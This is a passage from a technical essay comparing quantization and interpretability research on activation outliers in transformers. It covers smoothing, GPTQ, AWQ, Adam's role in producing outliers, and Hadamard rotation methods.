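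| Largest activation | 64 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Factor | 16 | 2 |
| Largest activation after smoothing | 4 | 0.5 |
| Largest weight after smoothing | 4 | 0.5 |

Smoothing reduces the spread between the activation channels from 64 to 8. If all the activations share one 8-bit scale, the step before smoothing is 64/127, or about 0.5, and the ordinary channel has two steps on either side of zero. Afterwards the step is about 0.03 and the channel has 16. The channel's weights lose precision, falling from 127 steps to 16 if they share a scale with the outlier channel's weights. Sixteen steps is tolerable, but on a 4-bit grid the same channel would have about one, and smoothing alone does poorly there.

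When the largest weights are equal, as here, a ratio $r$ between two activation channels becomes $r^{1-\alpha}$ in the activations and $r^{\alpha}$ in the weights. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.75 would cut the activation spread from 64 to 2.8 but give the weights a spread of 23. Xiao and colleagues used 0.5 for OPT and BLOOM, up to 0.9 for Llama 2, and 0.75 for GLM-130B, whose activations are harder to quantize. On OPT-175B, accuracy dropped when $\alpha$ was below about 0.4 or above about 0.6.

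These values came from a quick search on sample text. The channel maxima, measured on 512 sentences, are the only information the procedure takes from the activations.

### Accuracy and speed

Xiao and colleagues measured OPT-175B's average accuracy on four benchmarks. The 16-bit model scored 71.6%, and naive 8-bit quantization reduced this to 32.3%. LLM.int8(), which keeps the outlier channels in 16 bits, scored 71.4%. SmoothQuant-O3, the fastest version of their own method, scored 71.1% with a single activation scale per tensor, fixed in advance.

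LLM.int8() is slightly more accurate, but the two methods differ much more in speed. The table gives the time in milliseconds to process four passages at once on a single A100 processor.

| Model and passage length | 16-bit | LLM.int8() | SmoothQuant-O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, 256 tokens | 152.6 | 237.1 | 112.1 |
| OPT-13B, 512 tokens | 296.3 | 371.5 | 223.1 |
| OPT-30B, 256 tokens | 343.0 | 387.9 | 227.6 |
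| OPT-30B, 512 tokens | 659.9 | 654.9 | 458.4 |

LLM.int8() was 13% to 55% slower than the unquantized model in three of the four cases and matched it in the fourth. SmoothQuant-O3 was 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as the unquantized model in all four. The comparison is a little unfair to LLM.int8(), which Dettmers and colleagues designed to save memory. They report that it roughly doubles the speed of matrix products as large as those in a 175-billion-parameter model, and in the table its slowdown shrinks as the model and the passage grow.

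Both methods start from the same knowledge of outliers, but only Xiao and colleagues designed theirs around the kernel, which is good evidence for the engineering view. Splitting a matrix product in two is an obvious way to use the fact that outliers stay in the same feature dimensions, but it is inefficient on the hardware.

### An older formula from vision networks

The formula for the factor is also older than the research on outliers in language models. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) were trying to restore the accuracy that MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, lost when quantized. It classified 71.72% of the ImageNet test images correctly at full precision, but only 0.12% at 8 bits. A plot of the weights showed that some channels had far wider ranges than others in the same matrix, so one shared grid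 could not represent them all accurately.

Their remedy uses a property of ReLU. For any positive $s$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(sx)=s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so a factor can pass through the function unchanged. One can therefore divide the weights that produce a channel by $s_i$ and multiply the weights that read it by $s_i$, and the network computes what it did before. If the channel has range $r^{(1)}_i$ in the first weight matrix and $r^{(2)}_i$ in the second, the two ranges become equal when

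$$s_i=\frac{1}{r^{(2)}_i}\sqrt{r^{(1)}_i r^{(2)}_i}=\sqrt{\frac{r^{(1)}_i}{r^{(2)}_i}}.$$

For 64 and 0.25, the formula gives 16, as in the table above. Smoothing at $\alpha=0.5$ uses the same formula, with the largest activation in place of the first weight range. Without data or retraining, equalization brought MobileNetV2's 8-bit accuracy back to 69.91%, close to the 70.65% achieved with a separate scale for each channel.

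Meller and colleagues published a similar method in the same year. According to the 2021 white paper, their scaling factor also took account of the activations between the two layers. So two teams working on vision had the algebra in 2019. Xiao and colleagues cite the 2019 Qualcomm paper but object that equalization suppresses outliers in the weights and can't deal with those in the activations. That is a fair account of the method's purpose, but the mathematical step from handling weight outliers to handling activation outliers is short.

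Nagel and Blankevoort co-wrote both the equalization paper and the 2021 study of BERT. By September 2021 they had the equalization formula and knew that the large activations stay in the same few dimensions, yet none of the three remedies in the BERT study combined the two. SmoothQuant appeared fourteen months later, in November 2022. The delay counts against the idea that the method follows easily once someone has noticed the pattern in the activations. But it also gives little support to the view that outlier research made the methods possible, since no further finding about outliers was missing. Smoothing was probably also less necessary in 2021, because retraining a model of BERT's size was affordable.

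### Outlier Suppression

The closest forerunner, *Outlier Suppression*, came from researchers who did ask what causes outliers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticized earlier remedies for working around the outliers instead of removing them. They found that in BERT, LayerNorm's learned gain was extreme in the same dimensions as its output, including dimension 308, which Kovaleva and colleagues had identified a year earlier. Before the gain was applied, the values were much milder.

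They therefore took the gain out of LayerNorm, quantized the resulting milder values, and multiplied the next layer's weights by the gain instead. This is smoothing with $s_k$ set to the gain of channel $k$. Where the LayerNorm output also feeds a residual connection, they multiplied that branch by the gain separately. Xiao and colleagues refer to this technique for cases where they can't fold their own smoothing factor into an earlier layer.

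Wei and colleagues also tested how far they could clip a model's values before accuracy fell. When they clipped every value between 10 and 100 to 10 at the output of one nonlinear function in RoBERTa, accuracy on QNLI stayed at 91.02%. Clipping to a lower limit reduced it to 85.93%. The values they could safely clip came from only about 3% of the tokens, so they built a search that sets the clipping range token by token. With weights and activations in 6 bits, RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI was 34.9%. Moving the gain raised it to 53.5%, and adding the clipping raised it to 83.4%, compared with 87.8% at full precision.

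Outlier Suppression is an awkward case for the engineering view because it grew out of a small-scale mechanistic analysis. Wei and colleagues identified a component that amplifies outliers and built a method on that finding. But the method did not fully carry over to the largest models. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it scored 31.7% on OPT-175B, no better than naive quantization, while SmoothQuant-O3 scored 71.1% with the same kind of activation scale. It did better on GLM-130B, scoring 63.5% against 26.9% for naive quantization, though SmoothQuant-O3 reached 72.8%.

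The algebra suggests why a factor based on the measured maximum did better than removing the gain. The factor responds to the whole outlier, whatever its source, whereas removing the gain takes out only the part that the gain adds. The comparison was not quite even, though, because Wei and colleagues had designed and tested their gain-removal method on much smaller models.

### Scales for small groups

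Other quantization methods of 2022 made even less use of outlier research. In *ZeroQuant*, Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues (2022) plotted the activation range of each token in a GPT-3-style model with 350 million parameters. In the last layer the ranges ran from about 8 to about 35, so they gave each token its own scale, computed as the model ran. The ranges of the rows in one weight matrix differed by a factor of ten, so they divided the weights into groups with separate scales, and designed the groups to fit the tiles in which an A100 multiplies matrices. Ordinary 8-bit quantization raised the model's perplexity from 21.5 to 26.2, while ZeroQuant raised it only to 21.7.

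Park, Park and colleagues (2022) adopted group scales in *nuQmm* because weight matrices are wide. A scale for a whole row has to fit 1,024 weights in GPT-2 Medium and 12,288 in GPT-3, and the more weights share it, the worse it fits. They therefore had fewer weights share each scale. They also stored each weight as a sum of a few scaled plus and minus ones. Any three activations then have only eight possible signed sums, so the kernel computes these once and looks them up. They quantized only the weights and kept the activations at full precision, where outliers do no harm.

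Quantizing the weights and leaving the activations alone can still speed up a model that writes a reply for a single user. Such a model handles one token at a time, and the processor spends most of that time fetching weights from memory, so smaller weights help even if the arithmetic still runs in 16 bits. Xiao and colleagues agree that this holds for single tokens, but argue that 8-bit activations are worthwhile when a server processes long prompts or serves many users at once.

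### Rounding that corrects its own errors

GPTQ, one of the best-known weight-only methods, has a pedigree that leads away from language models altogether. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, adapted a method of their own, Optimal Brain Quantization, which in turn generalized a 1993 technique for deleting weights from a network, Optimal Brain Surgeon. The aim is to find rounded weights $\hat W$ that change a layer's output as little as possible on sample text:

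$$\min_{\hat W}\;\lVert XW-X\hat W\rVert^2$$

Rounding each weight to the nearest grid point ignores the fact that errors can cancel. Suppose that two weights are both 0.4, the grid consists of whole numbers, and the two inputs are nearly always equal. The pair contributes 0.8 times the input. Nearest rounding turns both weights into 0 and loses all of it. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1, so the error is 0.2 instead of 0.8. In general, after rounding weight $w_q$, it changes the weights that it has not yet rounded by

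$$\delta=-\frac{w_q-\mathrm{round}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q},\qquad H=2X^{\top}X,$$

where "round" means rounding to the grid. The matrix $H$ records how strongly the inputs vary together, and so which weights can make up for which.

The older method took about an hour on a vision network with 25 million parameters, and its running time grew with the cube of the matrix width. Frantar and colleagues made three numerical changes. They found that a cleverer rounding order hardly helped, so they rounded every output's weights in the same fixed order, which let all the outputs share one inverse matrix. They applied the corrections in blocks of 128 columns to make fuller use of the processor. They also replaced repeated matrix inversion with a more stable procedure, the Cholesky decomposition, because accumulated errors were spoiling layers in models above a few billion parameters. The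 resulting method could quantize a 175-billion-parameter model to 3 or 4 bits in about four hours on one processor, with little loss of accuracy.

Frantar and colleagues mention activation outliers only when describing LLM.int8() as related work, and say that activations are not a significant bottleneck in the settings they target. GPTQ still accounts for outliers because it measures error at the layer's output, so no one has to define an outlier or look for one. A channel whose activations are 64 times larger than another's has a diagonal entry in $H$ about 4,096 times larger, so an error in its weights counts for that much more. Later methods reviewed in *G²PTQ* continue in this direction by refining the error formula, for example by adding a gradient term that GPTQ omits or by replacing the layer's error with the whole model's.

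### AWQ

Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) is harder to classify. Ji Lin, the lead author of *AWQ* (2023), was also joint first author of *SmoothQuant*. The method quantizes only the weights, typically to 4 bits, and starts from the observation that some weights matter much more than others. According to *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025), protecting just 1% of the weights greatly reduces the error if they are chosen by the size of the activations they multiply.

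The direct way to protect the important weight channels would be to store them in 16 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) explains that AWQ avoids this because mixed precision complicates execution on the hardware. AWQ instead multiplies those channels by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor, as smoothing does. But AWQ keeps the activations in 16 bits, so the scaling is meant to reduce the error from rounding the weights. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, whatever the weight's size, and the activation then multiplies that error. If a channel's weights double and its activations halve, the error reaching the output halves, as long as the step stays the same. If the factor is too large, the enlarged weights increase the step, and neighbouring weights are rounded more coarsely.

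*Distribution-Aware Companding Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes and reuses AWQ's procedure for finding the factors. AWQ runs sample text through the model, records a typical activation size for each channel, raises those sizes to various powers to get candidate factors, and keeps the candidate that changes the layer's output least.

The survey *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) describes the channels that AWQ protects as those that generate outlier features, which would put the method close to the first view. The 1% finding is descriptive analysis and, like the removal tests on BERT, shows that a model depends heavily on a few channels. But AWQ's search treats activation size as a matter of degree, with no separate category for outliers, and uses the output error to set how much protection each channel gets. Like SmoothQuant, AWQ is best described as engineering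 that starts from a descriptive finding.

AWQ also shows that outliers still affect weight-only methods. In *SmoothQuant+*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that large activations amplify the rounding error of the weights, because the two are multiplied to give the error in a layer's output. They smoothed the Code Llama models before rounding the weights to 4 bits and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 51.2% at 16 bits, 46.3% with plain rounding, 50.6% with AWQ and 53.1% with smoothing. The lead over AWQ is only four problems, and they had tuned the smoothing on HumanEval's problem descriptions. The gap between plain rounding and either scaling method is more telling, although AWQ did worse than plain rounding on the 13-billion-parameter model.

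### Where the one fact came from

Defenders of the first view can reply that the engineering account takes the discovery of outliers for granted. Xiao and colleagues cite Dettmers and colleagues for the outliers' existence and their importance to accuracy. They cite the Qualcomm study of BERT for per-channel activation scales, and they say that their own simulated test agrees with its findings. SmoothQuant appeared three months after LLM.int8(), when its starting point was already in print.

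The engineers point out that Xiao and colleagues also plotted a badly quantized layer themselves. ZeroQuant is evidence that people can miss the pattern, which the engineers call hard to miss. Yao and colleagues knew the Qualcomm study and plotted activations too, but they plotted the range of each token, which hides the differences between channels. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, full 8-bit quantization reduced accuracy considerably. They tested the matrices one by one and traced the loss to the inputs of self-attention, one of the places where Dettmers and colleagues were finding outlier features at about the same time. Yao and colleagues could only conjecture that self-attention is especially sensitive in very large models. They left those inputs in 16 bits, so their lossless result on that model was not purely 8-bit. Xiao and colleagues later tried the same exemption on OPT-175B,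 and accuracy stayed close to chance.

The oversight is understandable. Yao and colleagues plotted a small model, and in small models outliers come and go from one layer and passage to the next. They also had few large open models on which to test their conjecture. But they were capable engineers with a plot, a failing model and a working method of elimination, and they still didn't find the fact that smoothing depends on. So the claim that debugging would have revealed it anyway is too confident, although it might have done so eventually, as it had at Qualcomm.

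Still, smoothing depends on earlier research only for the location of the outliers. It doesn't require knowing whether they matter to the model, because it leaves the output unchanged either way. The two studies that Xiao and colleagues cite for the outliers were also both attempts to make quantization work, so even a generous account of what smoothing owes to that research gives most of the credit to analysis by quantization researchers, and little to interpretability as a separate field.

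## The case that quantization research supplied interpretability with its question

The third view reverses the direction of influence, holding that interpretability researchers had a theory of the residual stream but little reason to examine its coordinates until quantization research gave them one. The best evidence is the introduction to a 2023 study of privileged bases by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They begin with Dettmers's outliers, coordinates up to 20 times larger than any others. They write that the obvious question for an interpretability researcher is what the outliers represent or do, but they chose to ask why the outliers line up with the coordinate axes.

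Someone who only wanted to quantize a model would have had no reason to ask that. The alignment is surprising only to someone who knows that rotating the stream need not change what the model computes, and that something in the model or its training must therefore be breaking the symmetry. Quantization research thus supplied an observation that contradicted an expectation from interpretability.

### Outliers in a 200-million-parameter model

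Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream 1,280 coordinates wide. Dettmers had reported that outliers appear inconsistently in models this small, but this one had enough to study. Elhage and colleagues used his threshold for outliers, a magnitude of 6, which came from quantization results.

They ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens through the model and counted the dimensions in each layer that ever exceeded 6. The count grew from layer to layer, and a typical layer had 20 to 60. This criterion is looser than the one Dettmers and colleagues used to find six dimensions in a much larger model, because it sets no minimum share of layers or tokens in which a dimension must exceed 6.

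Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis so that they could drop the threshold. Kurtosis should be about 3 if the model stores its features along random directions. That holds for a single token, whose features have fixed strengths. The strengths change from token to token, so pooling tokens would produce heavy tails even without special axes. The researchers therefore computed the kurtosis of each token's vector separately and averaged the results. The average was far above 3 on the model's own axes.

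### Normalization and rounding

LayerNorm was one suspect, because it depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has a single learned scale $\alpha$ and doesn't subtract the mean:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x)_i=\alpha\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

The denominator depends only on the vector's length, so this operation is the same in any rotated coordinates. The new model trained as well as the old one, and its tails were, if anything, heavier. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with several kinds of normalization and reached the same conclusion. Kurtosis was highest with the version of normalization that had no learned parameters.

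Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision of floating-point numbers. Adding 0.01 to a 16-bit number near 60 leaves it unchanged, so a model might benefit from keeping its large features in a few separate coordinates, where they don't cause small ones to be rounded away. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the finished model, multiplying a random rotation or its inverse into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. If the model needed its outliers on the axes for precision, the loss should have risen. The loss started at about 3.02 and rose only slightly on average, by much less than the usual difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

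### Training on rotated axes

Rounding could still have mattered during training, when gradients span many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, while the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the original, and the table shows where the heavy tails appeared.

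| Model | Kurtosis on the stream's axes | Kurtosis on the layers' axes |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | The same axes |
| One shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as without rotation |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

With a normalization that doesn't depend on the axes, the model with the shared rotation is the original model in different coordinates, because the inverse rotation at each layer's input undoes the rotation at the previous layer's output. The two models differ only in rounding, since the rotated model adds up its layers' results on rotated axes. The outliers still lined up with the layers' axes, so rounding in the residual stream can't be the reason they do.

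The independent rotations are more informative about the cause. They left the layers with no axes in common, and the outliers nearly vanished. Elhage and colleagues describe the layers of an ordinary model as "colluding" to establish outliers, each contributing a little along the same axes. The model without this alignment performed just as well, so they judged the alignment to be a side effect of training.

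### Why suspicion fell on Adam

What remained was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The gradient $g$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights by a fixed multiple of it. Adam, which developers use in some form for most transformers, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of its square:

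$$\text{SGD: } w\leftarrow w-\eta\, g\qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Adam does the squaring and the division separately for each weight, so the result depends on the axes. On the first step, the division leaves little more than the sign of each entry, so a gradient of $(3,-1)$ gives a step along $(1,-1)$. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about $(2.8, 1.4)$ and the step is along $(1,1)$, which is about $(1.4, 0)$ in the original axes. Adam therefore changes both weights when it runs in the original axes but only the first weight when it runs in the turned ones, while SGD moves along $(3,-1)$ in both cases.

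This fits the rotation experiments. In the model with the shared rotation, the outliers stayed on the layers' axes, where the weights are defined. Adam favoured different axes in each matrix of the model with independent rotations, so the outliers had no common axis on which to accumulate.

However, Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam by elimination, because it was the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation they knew of. They did not train a model without it. They wrote that an unidentified mechanism might also be at work, and listed further experiments they had decided not to run. Later authors have been less careful. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) takes the privileged coordinate axes as established, and writes in a post about the same work that Elhage and colleagues traced most of the effect to Adam, which is more than they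 had shown.

The algebra is now on firmer ground. An optimizer respects rotations if rotating the gradient $G$ by any orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates the update $\Phi$ in the same way:

$$\Phi(GQ)=\Phi(G)\,Q$$

Singh (2026) proved in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that no rule that applies one fixed nonlinear function to every entry separately can satisfy this condition. Adam fails it for most rotations, but satisfies it for those that only reorder the axes or flip their signs. Adam therefore treats axes differently from other directions without preferring one axis to another. That would explain why outliers sit on axes, and chance would determine which axes.

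Singh also tested this on transformers. An attention head depends on two of its weight matrices only through their product, so one can rotate both without changing what the head computes. Singh trained pairs of models that differed only by such a rotation. Under SGD the two models remained equivalent apart from rounding, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56%. Singh also trained a control pair that differed by a tiny random perturbation. The initial gap between the rotated models was about 10,000 times larger than the gap between the control models. This is direct evidence that Adam's axes affect what a transformer learns, but the rotations were inside attention heads, and a difference in weights does not necessarily produce outliers.

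Simpler models are sensitive in the same way. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) studied classifiers that separate two groups of data points. Adam can be better than gradient descent at finding a curved boundary, but even a small rotation of the data could make Adam learn a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's.

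The axes may also affect how well the optimizer works. Singh cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues in which Adam trained transformers less well after their parameter space was randomly rotated. Elhage and colleagues had rotated only the side of each matrix that connects to the residual stream, so their result shows that the stream's axes are dispensable, but not that all axes are.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

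Two researchers later followed up on the study by Elhage and colleagues with a test it had lacked. They trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. SGD with momentum averages recent gradients but, unlike Adam, doesn't rescale them weight by weight. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. They trained both models to the same loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps, so the difference isn't due to one model having learned less.

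They considered the case against Adam conclusive. It nearly is for a model of that size, but the model is only about a tenth the size of BERT-base and was trained on stories for small children. Outliers also become larger and more widespread as models grow, so the behaviour of a tiny model may be a poor guide to that of larger ones. Repeating the comparison at billions of parameters would be extremely expensive because SGD is so slow.

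Kaul and colleagues ran a larger version with 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models and ordinary web text. They trained the SGD models eight times as long as the others.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

RMSProp is roughly Adam without the averaging of gradients, and it still produced strong outliers. SGD with momentum, which has the averaging but not the rescaling, produced almost none and had the best perplexity of the four optimizers. So the rescaling causes the outliers. The kurtosis of 5.0 with SGD is still somewhat above 3, so a weak dependence on the axes may remain. Kaul and colleagues also found that the largest weights belonged to the outlier channels, as expected if the optimizer had been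 giving those weights unusually large updates.

He and colleagues varied the rescaling while keeping Adam. When $\epsilon$ is large compared with $\sqrt v$, Adam divides every weight's update by nearly the same number and behaves more like SGD with momentum. Raising $\epsilon$ reduced the outliers in a 130-million-parameter model. SGD also gave fewer outliers than Adam in image classification, where a simple network could be trained about equally fast with either, so SGD's slowness on text is unlikely to explain the difference.

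### What Adam does not explain

Adam alone, however, is apparently not enough to cause extreme outliers. Elhage and colleagues tested normalization by replacing one kind with another, which rules out LayerNorm's axis-dependence as the cause but not normalization itself. In another study, He and colleagues removed the normalization layers, reduced each layer's contribution to the stream, and added another mechanism to keep attention stable. They kept Adam and trained models of 7 billion parameters. On their slightly different measure, the usual design reached a kurtosis above 600, while the new one stayed below 10 with about the same loss. They changed several things at once, so normalization may not explain the whole difference, but they concluded that extreme outliers come from the combination of normalization and per-weight rescaling.

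Kaul and colleagues also found a result that the Adam hypothesis doesn't predict. They built a version of Adam that rescales on rotated axes, which should move any outliers off the model's own axes. In a GPT-2 model with ordinary attention, it reduced the kurtosis at tokens after the first from 142 to 20, but at the first token only from 515 to 446. In a model with the Llama 2 design, it reduced neither. The kurtosis fell close to 3 only when they also changed the softmax so that attention heads could attend to nothing. Adam therefore looks like a better explanation for outlier features than for the massive activations at the first token, and even its role in outlier features may depend on the model's design.

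Other researchers doubt that outliers are a side effect. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested the idea that massive activations arise because one stream has to hold both the model's intermediate work and its answer. Vemula gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected stream for the answer. The massive activations reappeared there, in fixed dimensions at the first token, so Vemula concluded that they probably have a function. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found that the outlier dimensions of the last layer serve to push the model towards predicting common words. The remaining dimensions counteract this when a common word would be wrong in context.

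These findings conflict with the 2023 study less than they seem to, because they are mostly answers to the question that Elhage and colleagues set aside. A model might need a large value in some direction, for example to favour common words, without needing that direction to be an axis. The independent rotations showed that a model can work without this alignment. They could not show whether it can work without large features, because kurtosis doesn't detect a large feature that points in a random direction. For the same reason, the low kurtosis of models trained with SGD doesn't prove that their large features are gone.

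### Other special directions

Some work from 2026 supports the idea that a transformer can use almost any axes. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 125-million-parameter models with a variant of Adam and found that two models with different random seeds represented the same concepts in unrelated directions, about 90 degrees apart. Oskin also chose a random set of directions before training and added a term to the loss that rewarded the middle layers for using it. The models adopted these directions, and their scores on later tests did not change. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes more generally that trained transformers with the same design compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, except for directions held in place by weights that the input and output share.

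The input and output weights also create special directions. A model scores each possible next token by comparing the final stream vector with a stored vector for that token. In 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda measured the stream relative to the stored vector of the token the model was about to predict. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the stream varied most from prompt to prompt. Guda then removed it and scrambled the few remaining directions with the most variation, which usually changed the output within the first two tokens. Scrambling random directions changed the output only after about 23 tokens. Directions like these matter because of their effect on the output, and they change with the predicted token, so they are privileged in a different sense from the fixed axes where the outliers occur.

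A few researchers think the coordinates themselves carry ordinary meaning. *Bag of Dims* describes features as patterns of plus and minus signs across the stream's coordinates and links up to 20% of these features to individual neurons, compared with none in random controls. But signs preserve much of a vector's direction in any coordinate system, so this is weaker evidence for special axes than the outliers are.

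Researchers have done less work on why layers share a coordinate frame. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that training can produce a shared frame in networks with residual connections, but leaves a rigorous account of the dynamics to later work. It also remains largely unexplained how Adam's rescaling makes a few coordinates enormous even though it treats all axes alike.

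### Who found the puzzle first

The natural objection to the third view is that BERT researchers had described outlier dimensions and asked what causes them before Dettmers did, and with no interest in quantization. But they did not have the contradiction that Elhage and colleagues started from. BERT's outliers also appeared in LayerNorm's gains, which belong to individual coordinates, so the researchers had an obvious place to look for a cause. And Luo's and Kovaleva's teams posted their papers before the 2021 framework set out the theory that the residual stream has no special axes.

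*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) is a better counterexample. The interpretability team at Conjecture, an AI safety company, published it on 4 January, ten weeks before the study by Elhage and colleagues. The team had plotted activations, weights and gradients in the GPT-2 models simply to see what they looked like. Most activations followed a nearly Gaussian curve, with a few extreme outliers. GPT-2 Small had one large positive dimension and one large negative one, and both persisted across tokens and layers.

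Conjecture called this consistency a puzzle and offered several guesses. The outliers might act as a bias or help with normalization, they might be spare dimensions where layers dump unwanted values, or they might be a numerical artifact. Conjecture also noticed that LayerNorm's gains had outliers and suggested a connection, but the test by Elhage and colleagues soon made that less likely. Conjecture credited neither Dettmers nor quantization research in the post.

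So an interpretability team could notice the outliers by looking at a model's numbers, and be puzzled by them. It is less certain that the team did so independently. LLM.int8() had been out for almost five months when *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* was posted, and the post calls it "known" that zeroing the outliers damages the model, without naming a source. In the comments on a copy of the post on a discussion forum, one reader pointed the team to the LLM.int8() paper, but was unsure when the team had done its work. Another objected that zeroing the outliers should do little harm if they were unwanted values.

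Conjecture's team wondered why the same dimensions stood out everywhere, but did not point out that, in theory, no dimension should. Levinson later re-examined the distributions described as "nearly Gaussian" and found that heavier-tailed curves fit better. The heavier tails need not indicate special axes, since Conjecture's histograms pooled many tokens, and pooling by itself makes tails heavier.

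Other interpretability researchers did name Dettmers. *Circuits In The Wild*, part of Nanda's list of open problems in the field, includes the question of what Dettmers's emergent features are and whether they map to anything interpretable. *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* later reported a learned feature that was active at the beginning and end of a text's first sentence, and suggested, without checking, that it matched Dettmers's outliers. Its position makes it seem more like a massive activation, which typically occurs at the first token and the first full stop.

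The third view is right about where Elhage and colleagues got their question, as they say themselves. It is less convincing if it means that interpretability would otherwise have missed the outliers, because Conjecture's team was already puzzling over them and might have needed only a few more months. The view also depends on counting Dettmers's work as quantization research. Dettmers had presented the same paper as a discovery about how transformers function, and Elhage and colleagues took up that part of his work.

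## Whether privileged-basis research led to rotation methods

*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes rotating a model before quantizing it to 4 bits. It cites two earlier works as inspiration: an interpretability study of privileged bases (Elhage and colleagues, 2023) and SliceGPT, a method for shrinking models. If research on privileged bases led to any quantization method, it was probably this one. But *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) described a very similar method about two months earlier, and it cites no interpretability papers.

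### What a rotation does to the numbers

Hadamard matrices are orthogonal matrices whose entries all have the same magnitude, so they spread a lone large value evenly over all the coordinates. Engineers build them by doubling:

$$A_2=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{2d}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}A_d&A_d\\A_d&-A_d\end{pmatrix}$$

In 4,096 dimensions, every entry of a normalized Hadamard matrix is 1/64 or −1/64, so rotating a vector whose only nonzero value is 67 gives 1.05 or −1.05 in every coordinate. The entries of a random orthogonal matrix have that magnitude only on average. The largest of the 4,096 entries in a row is nearly four times bigger, so the rotated vector would still have a value with a magnitude of about 4.

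Suppose the other 4,095 values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Before the rotation, the 4-bit step is 67/7, or about 9.6, and all of them round to zero. After the rotation, the largest coordinate is usually a little under 5, so the step is about 0.7 and most of the values no longer round to zero. Undoing the rotation doesn't magnify the rounding errors, because an orthogonal matrix preserves length.

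A Hadamard matrix can also create an outlier. If all 4,096 entries of a vector equal 1, multiplying by the matrix gives one 64 and 4,095 zeros. Engineers guard against this by first flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, which makes it very unlikely that a pattern in the data lines up with a row of the matrix.

None of this changes the model's output. Once the gains of RMSNorm are in the next weight matrix, it makes no difference whether a rotation $R$ comes before or after it:

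$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xR)\,R^{\top}=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$$

The weights that write to and read from the residual stream can therefore absorb the rotation, and the stream stays rotated from the first layer to the last without extra computation when the model runs.

### Incoherence

The first of these rotation methods for already trained language models came from a different branch of mathematics. Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced *QuIP* in July 2023 to store weights in 2 bits while leaving activations in 16. They began with the error formula that GPTQ minimizes, where a matrix $H$ records how strongly a layer's inputs vary together, and asked when GPTQ's corrections are certain to help. The eigenvalues of $H$ aren't enough to determine this. They proved that among all matrices with the same eigenvalues, there is always one for which corrected rounding does no better than uncorrected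 rounding. In this worst case $H$ is diagonal, which means that no two inputs vary together, so a change to one weight can't make up for an error in another.

The eigenvectors of a diagonal $H$ lie along the coordinate axes. Chee and colleagues wanted the opposite, which they call incoherence. A matrix $H$ is $\mu$-incoherent if no eigenvector $v$ has a large entry, and an $m\times n$ weight matrix $W$ is $\mu$-incoherent if no weight is large compared with the rest:

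$$|v_i|\le\frac{\mu}{\sqrt n},\qquad |W_{ij}|\le\mu\,\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The lowest possible $\mu$ is 1, which occurs when all entries have the same magnitude. An eigenvector that lies along an axis gives $\mu=\sqrt n$, or 64 in 4,096 dimensions, and a random rotation reduces that to below 10.

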